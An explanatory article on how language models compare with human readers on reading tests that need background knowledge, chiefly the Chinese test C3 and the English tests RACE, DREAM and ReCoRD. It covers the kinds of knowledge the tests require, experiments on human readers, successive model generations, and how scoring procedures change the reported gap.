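# The gap between language models and human readers on reading tests that need background knowledge

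## What is a knowledge-heavy reading test, and what do people bring to it?

A reading comprehension test consists of a passage and a set of questions about it. Schools and language examiners give these tests to people, and artificial intelligence researchers give them to computer programs in a field called machine reading comprehension. The program receives the passage and a question and returns an answer, which the researchers check against an official key. Because people can take the same test, their scores can be compared with the programs' scores on one scale.

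Readers can answer some questions by finding a sentence in the passage that gives the answer in the same words as the question, or nearly so. Other questions require prior knowledge, something the reader must add because the writer left it out, such as the meaning of an idiom, a fact of chemistry, or an idea of how families behave at New Year. For years, language models (programs that learn to predict words from large collections of text) scored far below people on tests that depend heavily on prior knowledge.

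### Formats and scores

The format of a test limits how much prior knowledge its questions can require. In a span test, such as the English test SQuAD from 2016, the model has to copy out a stretch of the passage as its answer. In a fill-in-the-blank or cloze test, the model has to restore a word, name or phrase that was removed from a text. The Chinese test ChID, for instance, removes idioms and offers several idioms of similar meaning as candidates for each blank. In free-form multiple choice, the question can take any shape, and the model picks one of several answer options, the wrong ones being called distractors.

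Free-form multiple-choice questions leave the most room for prior knowledge, because the correct option doesn't have to repeat the passage. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced C3, the first test of this kind for Chinese. It has 19,577 questions on 13,369 short passages, all from real and practice exams for people learning Chinese as a second language. About half the questions are about dialogues, and the rest are about stories, news reports, advertisements and other written texts. For 80.4% of the questions, the correct option does not appear word for word in the passage.

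For multiple choice the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model gets right. Span tests need something more forgiving, because a model may copy a word too many or too few. Their makers therefore often report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's words that belong to the official answer) with recall R (the share of the official answer's words that the model produced):

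F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the official answer is "Frederick Sanger" and the model returns "chemist Frederick Sanger", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test also has to be compared with the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. On C3 the chance level is 27.2%, slightly above one in four, because some questions have only two or three options. The human baseline is the score that a test's makers report for people. The gap is the human baseline minus the model's score on the same test, in percentage points. On C3, people scored 96.0% and the best model of 2019 scored 68.5%, a gap of 27.5 points.

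### A dialogue about train tickets

One C3 dialogue takes place shortly before Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday. A woman asks a man whether he has bought his ticket. He says he queued all day at the station but was told there are no tickets left until after the holiday. She tells him he can just as well come back then. He can't, because his company expects him in the office on the sixth day of the new year, so he suggests that she and his dad come to Shanghai instead. She says she is too old for the journey. He says it is not hard and that he will buy the tickets.

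The question is how the speakers are related, and the options are father and daughter, mother and son, classmates, and colleagues. Neither speaker mentions the relationship, and none of the nouns in the options appears in the English translation of the dialogue. A reader reaches "mother and son" by combining several inferences. Grown children who work in distant cities commonly travel to their parents for Spring Festival, so "come back" probably means coming home. A man who invites "you and my dad" as a pair is most likely talking to his mother. Someone too old to travel probably belongs to an older generation than a man with an office job, which counts against classmates and colleagues. The older speaker is the woman, which counts against father and daughter. These inferences could be wrong, since she might be his stepmother, but they are enough to choose among four options.

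The other two questions on the same dialogue draw on different knowledge. One is about the man's difficulty, which is that he has not bought his ticket. He doesn't say it in those words, so the reader has to infer it from his account of the queue. The other is about his suggestion, and the reader only needs to know the language well enough to recognise "could you and my dad come to Shanghai" as an invitation.

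### Kinds of prior knowledge

Sun and colleagues sorted questions by what a reader needs to answer them. Matching questions, whose answers appear in the passage in the same or nearly the same words, seldom need prior knowledge. For the other questions, they distinguished three main kinds of prior knowledge.

Linguistic knowledge covers vocabulary, idioms, proverbs, negation, synonyms and sentence structure. In one C3 passage, the writer Shen Ts'ung-wen walks into his first lecture and sees a dense crowd of students, described by a Chinese phrase that contains the word "black". The question is what the phrase refers to. A reader who knows the phrase chooses "many people came to listen", while a reader who recognises only the word "black" may choose the wrong option, that the room was dark.

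Domain-specific knowledge consists of facts and concepts from a particular subject. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Knowledge Based Machine Reading Comprehension*, a separate project on English. The question is who discovered the chemical composition of proteins, and the answer, Frederick Sanger, appears in the text as the discoverer of the sequence of amino acids. Only a reader who knows that proteins consist of amino acids can connect the question to the text.

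General world knowledge, also called common sense, is everyday knowledge that a writer assumes readers have. When Shen writes on the blackboard that the crowd frightened him, the students laugh in a friendly way and applaud. The correct option is that they showed understanding and encouraged him, and a reader needs some experience of people to hear understanding in laughter. Sun and colleagues divided this kind into eight subtypes:

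- Arithmetic: calculating, comparing quantities, converting units.
- Connotation: the feeling or tone behind words, as when one speaker marvels that a friend became a manager so young and the other agrees that it is not easy. The tone is praise.
- Cause-effect: knowing that one event brings about another, typically for "why" questions where the passage gives no reason.
- Implication: main points, opinions, suggestions or predictions that the text leaves unexpressed and that rewording its sentences would not yield. The man's trouble with his ticket belongs here.
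- Part-whole: knowing that one thing is a part, member or kind of another. A reader who knows that teaching is a job can give "profession" as the topic of a chat about classmates who became teachers.
- Precondition: knowing what must have happened first. Nobody shops in a supermarket without having gone to one.
- Scenario: how people behave, where and when they do it, and what this reveals about who they are and how they are related. The question about mother and son is a scenario question.
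- Other: whatever fits none of these.

### How many questions need it

Two of the paper's authors labelled 600 C3 questions by hand to see how common each kind is, along with 150 questions each from RACE, DREAM and DuReader. RACE and DREAM are English multiple-choice tests drawn from exams for Chinese learners of English, with written texts in RACE and dialogues in DREAM. DuReader is a Chinese test with questions from search-engine logs and free-form written answers.

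| Share of sampled questions (%) | C3, all | C3, dialogues | C3, written texts | DREAM | RACE | DuReader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 13.2 | 14.3 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 62.0 |
| Any prior knowledge | 86.8 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 85.3 | 38.0 |
| Linguistic | 39.8 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 22.0 |
| Domain-specific | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| General world | 57.3 | 64.0 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
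| – Arithmetic | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| – Connotation | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| – Cause-effect | 10.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| – Implication | 19.0 | 20.3 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| – Part-whole | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| – Precondition | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| – Scenario | 17.0 | 24.3 | 9.6 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| – Other | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

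The shares for the three kinds of knowledge add up to more than the 86.8% total because one question can need several kinds. The total is easy to misread because it includes questions that require only knowing a synonym. Subtracting the shares for general world and domain-specific knowledge from the total shows that at least 28.7% of C3 questions need only linguistic knowledge. The share that needs common sense is 57.3%.

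Dialogues rely on common sense more than written texts do, in both languages. Sun and colleagues suggest that people in conversation leave out what they assume the other person knows, such as their relationship, and the scenario row fits this well. DuReader has a zero for general world knowledge because people rarely ask a search engine questions whose answers are obvious to everyone.

The two annotators' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed on 81% of cases. That is respectable for judgements of this sort, but the annotators knew the scheme well and still disagreed on many questions, and the line between rewording a sentence and drawing an implication from it is not sharp. The samples are also small. By the usual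 formula, sampling error alone is nearly 3 points either way for C3 and 5 or 6 for RACE, so the ranking of C3, RACE and DREAM means little. The gap between these three and DuReader is far too large to be explained by chance.

### What knowledge does for human readers

People also depend on prior knowledge when they read, and psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of how. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish two results of reading. The textbase is the meaning the text expresses, sentence by sentence and topic by topic. The situation model is a mental model of what the text is about, and building one generally requires knowledge from outside the text. In their simplest example, a turtle sits on a log while a fish swims under the log. Readers know at once that the turtle is above the fish. They could work this out by rule, but most people just picture the scene, using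 what they know about turtles, logs and water.

In a longer example, a text on the heart describes blood flowing from the atria into the ventricles through openings in the walls between them. A reader who does not recall how the chambers are laid out can still repeat the sentences and tell that they are about valves. That reader has a textbase but cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works. A matching question in C3 needs only a textbase, while the question about mother and son needs a situation model.

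The best-known experiment on the subject is reported in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*. Recht and Leslie (1988) chose 64 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils and sorted them into four groups of 16 by reading comprehension and knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning and retold it, and the researchers counted how many of the text's 197 ideas the pupil recalled. Poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who knew little about it, averaging 113.8 ideas against 68.4. Good readers who knew baseball averaged 131.5, and poor readers who knew little about it averaged 48.4.

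Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge can make up for weak reading, because the difference between good and poor readers was not statistically significant across their measures taken together. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, object that failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none. The groups were small, and Recht and Leslie had left out the poor readers with the weakest vocabulary. The objection is sound, and the published figures give it further support that Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn do not mention. Good readers recalled 18 to 20 more ideas than poor readers at both levels of knowledge. That difference would have been significant if retelling had been tested alone, using the error variance that Recht and Leslie report (F of about 7.2, against 83.5 for knowledge). So reading skill probably did matter, although knowledge mattered about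 three times as much, at least for remembering this story.

*Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance* (Schneider, Korkel and Weinert, 1989), a German study with 576 children, comes closer to a test like C3 than a recall task does, because it included questions that required inferences. The children heard a story about a soccer match on tape and could read along. Among fifth graders, soccer experts with low verbal aptitude scored 2.49 out of 3 on inferences, and novices with high aptitude scored 1.36. This is a coarse measure, because there were only three inference items. *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension* (2021), a review of 23 studies of primary-school children, found that knowledge helped weak readers recall a text almost as well as strong readers, but only partly made up for weak reading when they had to make inferences.

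Readers can also have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it. In a classic experiment that Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe, Bransford and Johnson gave people a passage about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. Every word is familiar, but the passage makes almost no sense until the reader learns that it is about washing clothes. Everybody in the experiment presumably knew about laundry but lacked the cue to use that knowledge. The 2021 review likewise distinguishes knowledge that is available in memory from knowledge that a reader can easily reach. The distinction matters for models as well, since one cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether a model lacked a fact or failed to apply it.

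### Five generations of models

The programs that researchers have set against human readers fall into five generations, according to how people build them.

Word-matching rules involve no learning. The version that Sun and colleagues ran on C3 combines the question with each option and finds the part of the passage that shares the most words with the combination, giving more weight to informative words. It also favours options whose words appear close to the question's words in the passage. On the question about mother and son, such a rule has almost no shared words to count.

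Recurrent networks are neural networks that process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Researchers train them on thousands of questions from the test's own training set. Co-Matching, the example on C3, compares the passage with the question and with an answer option, and learns from the training questions which patterns of agreement go with a correct answer. Nearly everything such a network has learned comes from those questions, apart from its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture which words appear in similar contexts.

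Fine-tuned pretrained models get most of their training before they are adapted to the test. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. For C3, the model takes the passage, the question and one option as a single sequence and scores that option. The option with the highest score is the answer. Whatever the model learned in pretraining is stored in its weights, and this parametric knowledge is the first plausible source of the common sense that the questions require.

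Prompted large language models are much bigger and learn to predict the next word. They need no further training on the test. The researcher puts the passage, question and options into the prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model writes its answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 popularized this method in 2020.

Reasoning models are large language models further trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Given the train-ticket dialogue, such a model can first write that the woman is older than the man and that he pairs her with his father, then choose an option.

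## How large was the gap, and how has it changed with each generation of models?

On C3, word-matching rules scored 52.9 points below people, and the best fine-tuned model of 2019 scored 27.5 points below. Two years later the gap was 9.3 points, and in April 2025 Huawei reported a model 3 points above the human baseline. Scores on RACE and ReCoRD have also risen to about human level. Progress was less steady than it appears from these scores, because researchers score different generations of models by different procedures. On RACE, using a different procedure can change the same model's score by 30 points.

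### C3 in 2019

The cleanest comparison comes from 2019, when Sun and colleagues tested three generations of models on the same C3 questions. Guessing scored 27.2%, word-matching rules 43.1%, the recurrent network Co-Matching 49.8% and BERT 64.5%. BERT-wwm-ext, a BERT with more pretraining, was the best model at 68.5%. The human baseline of 96.0% comes from only a labelled subset of the questions. The largest gain between generations, 14.7 points, came with pretraining, but the best model still covered only 60% of the distance between guessing and the human score.

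A fine-tuned BERT, as noted, scores the options one at a time. In the sequence for option i, a marker stands at the start and separators stand between the passage, the question and the option. If the sequence is longer than 512 tokens (the words or characters that the model processes as units), the program shortens the longest part. BERT then produces a list of 768 numbers at the position of the opening marker. This list, Sᵢ, serves as a summary of the whole sequence. A final layer with 768 weights of its own, W, reduces it to a single score:

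Pᵢ = Sᵢ · W

The softmax function turns the scores of all the options into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Pⱼ)

If four options score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 61% and becomes the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts W and BERT's other weights to give the correct option a higher probability on the training questions. BERT compares the options only in the last step, so it cannot first rule out "father and daughter" and then choose from what is left, as a person could with the train-ticket dialogue.

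All four pretrained models in the 2019 comparison had the same number of layers and hidden units, so the differences between their scores come from pretraining. BERT learned by filling in single Chinese characters and BERT-wwm by filling in whole words, but both scored 64.5%. BERT-wwm-ext also filled in whole words and trained on far more text, which raised its score by 4 points. According to *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), BERT was pretrained on about 0.4 billion tokens of Chinese Wikipedia, and BERT-wwm-ext on 5 billion more.

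### The slow return on extra questions

The other obvious remedy was more training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-wwm-ext on one eighth of C3's 11,869 training questions, then two eighths, and so on up to the full set. Each doubling of the number of questions raised accuracy by about the same number of points. They projected that even with 100,000 questions, the model would still score far below people.

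They also tested this with real data. RACE and DREAM need much the same mix of prior knowledge as C3, so they ran both through Google Translate and added the resulting 94,000 Chinese questions to the training set. Accuracy on the development questions, which researchers keep out of training to check progress, rose from 67.8% to 72.4%. That is a gain of 4.6 points from nearly nine times as much data, or about 1.5 points per doubling. People scored 97.0% on the development questions. At the same rate, the model would have needed another 17 doublings, or some 13 billion questions, to catch up. That is too far to extrapolate for a reliable forecast, but it suggests that training on more exam questions could do little for a model of this size.

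Translating the English questions probably made them less useful for training. With the translated questions alone, the model scored 67.1%, slightly less than it did with C3's own training questions, even though there were about eight times as many translated questions. Leaving the questions in English did not help either. A multilingual BERT fine-tuned on C3 and the original English questions scored 63.4%, below the 65.7% of a Chinese BERT fine-tuned on C3 alone, although the multilingual model may have been weaker in Chinese to begin with.

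### C3 since 2020

Larger pretrained models narrowed the gap more than extra questions had. Xu and colleagues included C3 as one of the nine tests in CLUE, a benchmark for Chinese language understanding, and listed scores for nine pretrained models. The best on C3, ALBERT-xxlarge, reached 73.3%, which was 22.7 points below the human score. This was the widest gap in the benchmark. On the other eight tests, the best model trailed people by 0.4 to 16.6 points.

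Model size made a large difference. RoBERTa-wwm-ext scored 63.9% in its base version and 72.3% in its large one, while ALBERT-tiny, with only four layers, scored 31.9%, not far above guessing. But larger models did not always score higher, and RoBERTa-large, at 63.4%, was slightly below the ordinary BERT.

In 2021 the gap shrank much further, to 9.3 points. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described a model from the Chinese company Baidu with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 375 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 86.7% on C3. CPM-2, another Chinese model of about the same size, had scored 86.1%. C3 had not gained any training questions since BERT-wwm-ext, so nearly all of the 18-point improvement must have come from bigger models and more pretraining.

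In the same paper, ERNIE 3.0 had a much lower C3 score without fine-tuning, 52.6%, which was barely better than that of the recurrent network of 2019. Three other Chinese models scored between 49.8% and 54.5% in this zero-shot setting, in which a model gets no training questions or solved examples.

Later scores look just as erratic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a score of 78.6% on C3 for its new model. DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned ERNIE 3.0 but scored 8 points lower. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time, scored 79.7% in the same comparison. Four months later, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reported 99.0%. These scores probably come from different procedures, since it is hard to believe that models became worse readers for three years and then improved by 20 points in four months.

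### What the scoring procedure does

A base model has only learned to continue text, and nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or answer questions. Researchers therefore often rank the answer options by likelihood. They give the model the passage and the question, add one option, and compute how probable that option is as a continuation. Long options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually correct for length. One common correction takes the nth root for an option of n tokens:

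L = [P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(xₙ)]^(1/n)

Here P(xₖ) is the probability of token k given all the text before it, and the model's answer is the option with the highest L. Technical reports often use perplexity, which is 1/L, and choose the option with the lowest value. ERNIE 3.0's zero-shot score and DeepSeek's scores on C3 and RACE are based on perplexity.

A sentence's likelihood also depends on how common its wording is. One of the wrong options in the train-ticket dialogue is that things are expensive during the Spring Festival. That sentence could appear in almost any text about the holiday, and it may get a high probability for this reason alone. A correct option with odd wording or an unusual word may get a lower probability than a wrong one.

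The alternative is to give the model the passage, the question and all the lettered options in one prompt, and have it answer with a letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compared this method with likelihood scoring on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. On the high-school part of RACE, with no solved examples in the prompt, Codex scored 52.3% by likelihood and 82.1% by letter.

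That is a difference of 29.8 points with the same model and the same questions. If anything, the comparison favored likelihood, because Robinson and colleagues tried several corrections and reported whichever scored best on the test. They also found support for their explanation by randomly changing the capitalization of the options, which altered how probable the options were as text but not what they meant. On a sample of middle-school questions, the best likelihood score fell from 66.4% to 57.0%, while the letter score fell from 89.4% to 88.8%.

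Robinson and colleagues also blame likelihood ranking for never showing the model the options together. This can only be part of the problem, since BERT also scored C3's options one at a time. A more important difference is probably that BERT had been fine-tuned to score options for correctness, while a base model's probabilities reflect how people write.

Ranking answers by likelihood was a reasonable choice for the models of 2020. On the middle-school questions, the original GPT-3 scored higher when its answers were ranked by likelihood (57.2%) than when it chose a letter (50.2%). It had trouble connecting letters with options, and in one example it still chose A after the researchers had moved a different answer there. Codex and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had much less of this problem, and both scored about 89% by letter. Likelihood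 ranking gives scores that are much too low for models that can handle the exam format.

Taking a model's answer from its token probabilities can also go wrong when the options are short labels. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a RACE question with a short note about its passage and asked how many of 100 readers with only that note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. One small model, Qwen3-4B, started by answering the quoted question, so its most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases. The five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing only those five probabilities still produces a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right.

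This experiment measured forecasts, not accuracy on RACE. When Guo and colleagues asked the same three models for an answer letter, the most probable letter matched the one the model wrote in every case where they could identify a written answer. So for ordinary multiple-choice questions, it seems to matter little whether researchers take the letter from the probabilities or from the reply. It matters much more whether they ask for a letter or rank the full text of the options.

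### RACE since 2017

*RACE* (2017), by Lai and colleagues, introduced a test of the same name with a middle-school part and a high-school part. It put the ceiling for human readers at 94.5% overall, with 95.4% for middle school and 94.2% for high school. Paid crowd workers scored only 85% on the middle-school part and 70% on the high-school part, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which human score is used. The gaps given here use the ceiling. The best recurrent network of 2017 scored 44.1%, 50.4 points below the ceiling.

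Fine-tuned models had nearly closed this gap by 2020. The best earlier system in the comparison by Robinson and colleagues was a 2020 model built specially for such tests. It scored 92.8% on the middle-school part and 89.8% on the high-school part, leaving gaps of 2.6 and 4.4 points. It beat the crowd workers by 8 and 20 points. Codex came fairly close without training on RACE, scoring 90.3% and 86.2% with a few solved examples in its prompt.

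In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the RACE scores drop back to 67.1% and 51.3%. They come from likelihood ranking and are almost the same as the 67.5% and 52.3% that Codex scored with that method two years earlier. Llama 3.1 did only a little better, at 74.2% and 56.8%. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was a far stronger model than Codex. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, it scored 87.1% with five solved examples in the prompt, and Codex scored 69.5%. Likelihood scores on RACE have hardly changed as models have improved, so they are nearly useless for measuring the gap.

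The newest RACE scores come from the chip maker NVIDIA, which uses the test to compare base models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 88.0% and 90.1% for two small models, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 89.5% to 91.0% for three larger ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) lists 92.0% to 93.3% for five of the largest open models, including 93.2% for a later version of DeepSeek's model. NVIDIA's table reports zero-shot accuracy but labels the test only as RACE, so the later DeepSeek model is 26 points above its predecessor if the score is for the middle-school part and 42 points above if it is for the high-school part. Better training may explain some of that gain, but a different way of prompting or scoring is a much more likely cause of a jump this large. The best of these models scores 1.2 points below the ceiling of 94.5%.

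*Pangu Ultra* has a higher RACE score, 97.0% on both parts, but its comparison with other models is unfair. Its C3 and RACE figures for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 match DeepSeek's to the decimal, so Huawei almost certainly took them from DeepSeek's report, which used likelihood ranking. Huawei says it scored most of its tests by exact matching with the official answer. The lead of 20 points on C3 and 46 points on high-school RACE is then mostly due to the difference in scoring methods.

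Pangu Ultra's scores are also odd because they are whole numbers on C3, both parts of RACE and ten other tests in the same table, while the other models' scores seldom are. Either Huawei rounded them or it used samples of about 100 questions. In a sample of 100, a score of 99 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 95% and almost 100%, so it would not prove that the model beats people, who scored 96.0%. The questions had also been online for more than five years by then, and some may have been in the training data. Despite these doubts, a modern model that answers by letter very probably does about as well as people on C3. RACE needs a similar mix of knowledge, and five models, each from a different developer, score within 3 points of its ceiling.

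### DREAM, Cosmos QA and ReCoRD

Procedure also affected scores on DREAM, the English counterpart of C3's dialogues. Robinson and colleagues found that Codex, given no solved examples, scored 72.7% when answers were ranked by likelihood and 91.3% when it chose a letter. With seven examples in the prompt, it scored 94.1% by letter, above the previous best of 92.6% from a specialised model. The researchers did not compare Codex with people, but the maximum score is 100%, so the gap on DREAM was at most 5.9 points in 2022.

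Cosmos QA is a multiple-choice test that asks readers to infer what short English texts leave unstated. Codex scored 43.0% when its answers were chosen by the likelihood of each option's text and 75.5% when it answered with a letter, the largest difference on any of the tests Robinson and colleagues used. They attribute the difference to irregular spacing in the questions and options, which lowers the probability of the text but hardly affects that of a letter. With solved examples in its prompt, Codex scored 83.5% on the private test set, well below the 91.8% of UNICORN, a 2021 model fine-tuned for common-sense questions. Since human readers could score no higher than 100%, they led UNICORN by at most 8.2 points. These scores are from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about current models.

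On ReCoRD, fine-tuned models had passed people by the middle of 2021. ReCoRD gives the reader a news article and a statement about it with a name missing, which the reader has to pick from the article. People scored an F1 of 91.7. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues, the English version of ERNIE 3.0 scored 94.7 in July 2021, and two American models, DeBERTa and a version of T5, scored 94.5 and 94.2. The order is the same under exact match, which counts only answers identical to the official one, with 91.3% for people and 94.2% for ERNIE 3.0. This gap may have closed early partly because the answer to a ReCoRD question always appears in the article, while the answer to a C3 question usually does not appear in the passage.

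### The scores side by side

The table collects these results. A negative gap means the model scored higher than people. "Likelihood" means the model ranked the options by their probability as text, and "letter" means it chose a letter from a list of all the options.

| Test | Year | System | Procedure | Score | Human baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 2019 | Word-matching rules | Shared words | 43.1 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
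| C3 | 2019 | Co-Matching | Trained on C3 | 49.8 | 96.0 | 46.2 |
| C3 | 2019 | BERT | Fine-tuned | 64.5 | 96.0 | 31.5 |
| C3 | 2019 | BERT-wwm-ext | Fine-tuned | 68.5 | 96.0 | 27.5 |
| C3 | 2020 | ALBERT-xxlarge | Fine-tuned | 73.3 | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| C3 | 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Fine-tuned | 86.7 | 96.0 | 9.3 |
| C3 | 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Likelihood | 52.6 | 96.0 | 43.4 |
| C3 | 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 base | Likelihood | 78.6 | 96.0 | 17.4 |
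| C3 | 2025 | Pangu Ultra base | Exact match | 99.0 | 96.0 | −3.0 |
| RACE, both parts | 2017 | Best recurrent network | Trained on RACE | 44.1 | 94.5 | 50.4 |
| RACE, high school | 2020 | Best specialised model | Fine-tuned | 89.8 | 94.2 | 4.4 |
| RACE, high school | 2022 | Codex | Likelihood | 52.3 | 94.2 | 41.9 |
| RACE, high school | 2022 | Codex | Letter | 82.1 | 94.2 | 12.1 |
| RACE, high school | 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 base | Likelihood | 51.3 | 94.2 | 42.9 |
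| RACE, high school | 2025 | Pangu Ultra base | Exact match | 97.0 | 94.2 | −2.8 |
| RACE | 2026 | Mistral Large 3 base | Zero-shot accuracy | 93.3 | 94.5 | 1.2 |
| DREAM | 2022 | Codex | Letter, 7 examples | 94.1 | – | at most 5.9 |
| Cosmos QA | 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 91.8 | – | at most 8.2 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Fine-tuned | 94.7 | 91.7 | −3.0 |

Only comparisons between rows with the same procedure show progress. The longest such series is the fine-tuned models on C3, whose gap with people fell from 31.5 points to 9.3 in two years. These models trained on thousands of questions in the test's format. The prompted models did not, and a person taking the exam would not have practiced on that many. A prompted model that matches a fine-tuned one has therefore done so with much less preparation for that test.

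None of the systems in the table is a reasoning model. Huawei ran C3 and RACE only on the base version of Pangu Ultra. It tested the finished version, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason, on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. NVIDIA also lists RACE among the tests for its base models.

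## On which kinds of question do models fall furthest behind?

The best model of 2019 trailed people by 27.5 points on C3, and nearly all of that gap seems to have come from questions that need prior knowledge. Sun and colleagues compared BERT-wwm-ext with people on 300 development questions they had labelled by hand, half on written texts and half on dialogues. On matching questions, the model scored 100.0% for written texts and 85.2% for dialogues, and people made no mistakes. On questions that need prior knowledge, the model scored 62.6% for written texts and 68.3% for dialogues, while people scored 95.7% and 97.6%.

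### C3 by type of question

| Kind of question | Written texts: model | People | Gap | Dialogues: model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 14.8 |
| Any prior knowledge | 62.6 | 95.7 | 33.1 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 29.3 |
| Linguistic | 61.2 | 97.7 | 36.5 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 31.4 |
| General world | 64.8 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 70.0 | 96.3 | 26.3 |
| – Cause-effect | 66.7 | 95.2 | 28.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
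| – Implication | 70.0 | 86.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 95.5 | 40.9 |
| – Scenario | 60.0 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 83.9 | 96.8 | 12.9 |
| – Part-whole | 40.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Answer rests on one sentence | 71.1 | 97.4 | 26.3 | 82.4 | 97.1 | 14.7 |
| Answer rests on several sentences | 61.1 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 68.1 | 98.3 | 30.2 |

Working back from the percentages gives 38 matching questions and 262 that need prior knowledge. The model got 34 of the matching questions and 171 of the others right, while people got 38 and 253. People therefore gave 86 more correct answers than the model, and 82 of those were on questions that need prior knowledge.

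With the halves combined, the model trailed human readers by 34.6 points on questions that need linguistic knowledge and by 27.2 points on those that need general world knowledge. Some questions belong to both groups, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Still, the sample does not support the idea that the models of 2019 had the linguistic knowledge they needed and lacked only common sense.

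The finer rows are much less reliable. The part-whole percentages are consistent with five questions on written texts and six on dialogues, so a single answer moves a score by 20 or 17 points. The largest gap in the table, 60 points, comes from three questions that the model missed and people didn't. The model's two correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy from about 5% to 85%. There are more implication questions (30 on written texts and 22 on dialogues), but the model's lower score on dialogues could still be due to chance.

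On dialogues, BERT-wwm-ext answered 26 of 31 scenario questions correctly, its best result for any sizeable kind of knowledge. This is surprising because the train-ticket question about mother and son, which is a scenario question, looks like one that a 2019 model would get wrong. One possible reason, which Sun and colleagues did not test, is that examiners often use such questions and the answers come from a small set of relationships, jobs and places, so the model could learn typical clues from thousands of training questions.

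Over both halves, the gap was also larger when the reader needed several sentences to support the answer (31.4 points) than when one was enough (22.7 points). This difference, too, is only a little larger than chance would often produce.

### Wrong answers that resemble the passage

Sun and colleagues found a better predictor of the models' mistakes in the answer options. They measured how much more a distractor resembles the passage than the correct option does:

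γᵢ = S(wᵢ, d) − S(c, d)

Here wᵢ is a distractor, c is the correct option and d is the passage. S is a similarity score based on edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn an option into part of the passage. S is 1 if the option appears in the passage word for word and 0 if the two have no character in common. A positive γᵢ means the distractor looks more like the passage than the correct option does.

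The question about Shen Ts'ung-wen's crowded lecture is an example, taking S as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the option's length. One wrong option, that the classroom was dark, has four characters in Chinese. Two of them form the word for "classroom", which is in the passage, so the option needs two edits and S = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The correct option, that many people came to listen, has five characters. Its last two appear together in the passage, where Shen writes that there are many people, so it needs three edits and S = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The distractor's plausibility is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so a reader who went by resemblance alone would choose the dark classroom.

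The value is −0.9, for example, when the passage contains the correct option word for word and the closest distractor scores only 0.1. Co-Matching, BERT and BERT-wwm-ext all scored 90% or more on questions where the largest value was below −0.8. Their accuracy fell steadily as the value rose, and all three scored below their own averages when a distractor's value was above 0. Most of BERT-wwm-ext's lead over BERT came from these harder questions. Sun and colleagues did not report human accuracy by this value, but people got 97.0% of the development questions right, so most of the models' decline must have widened the gap.

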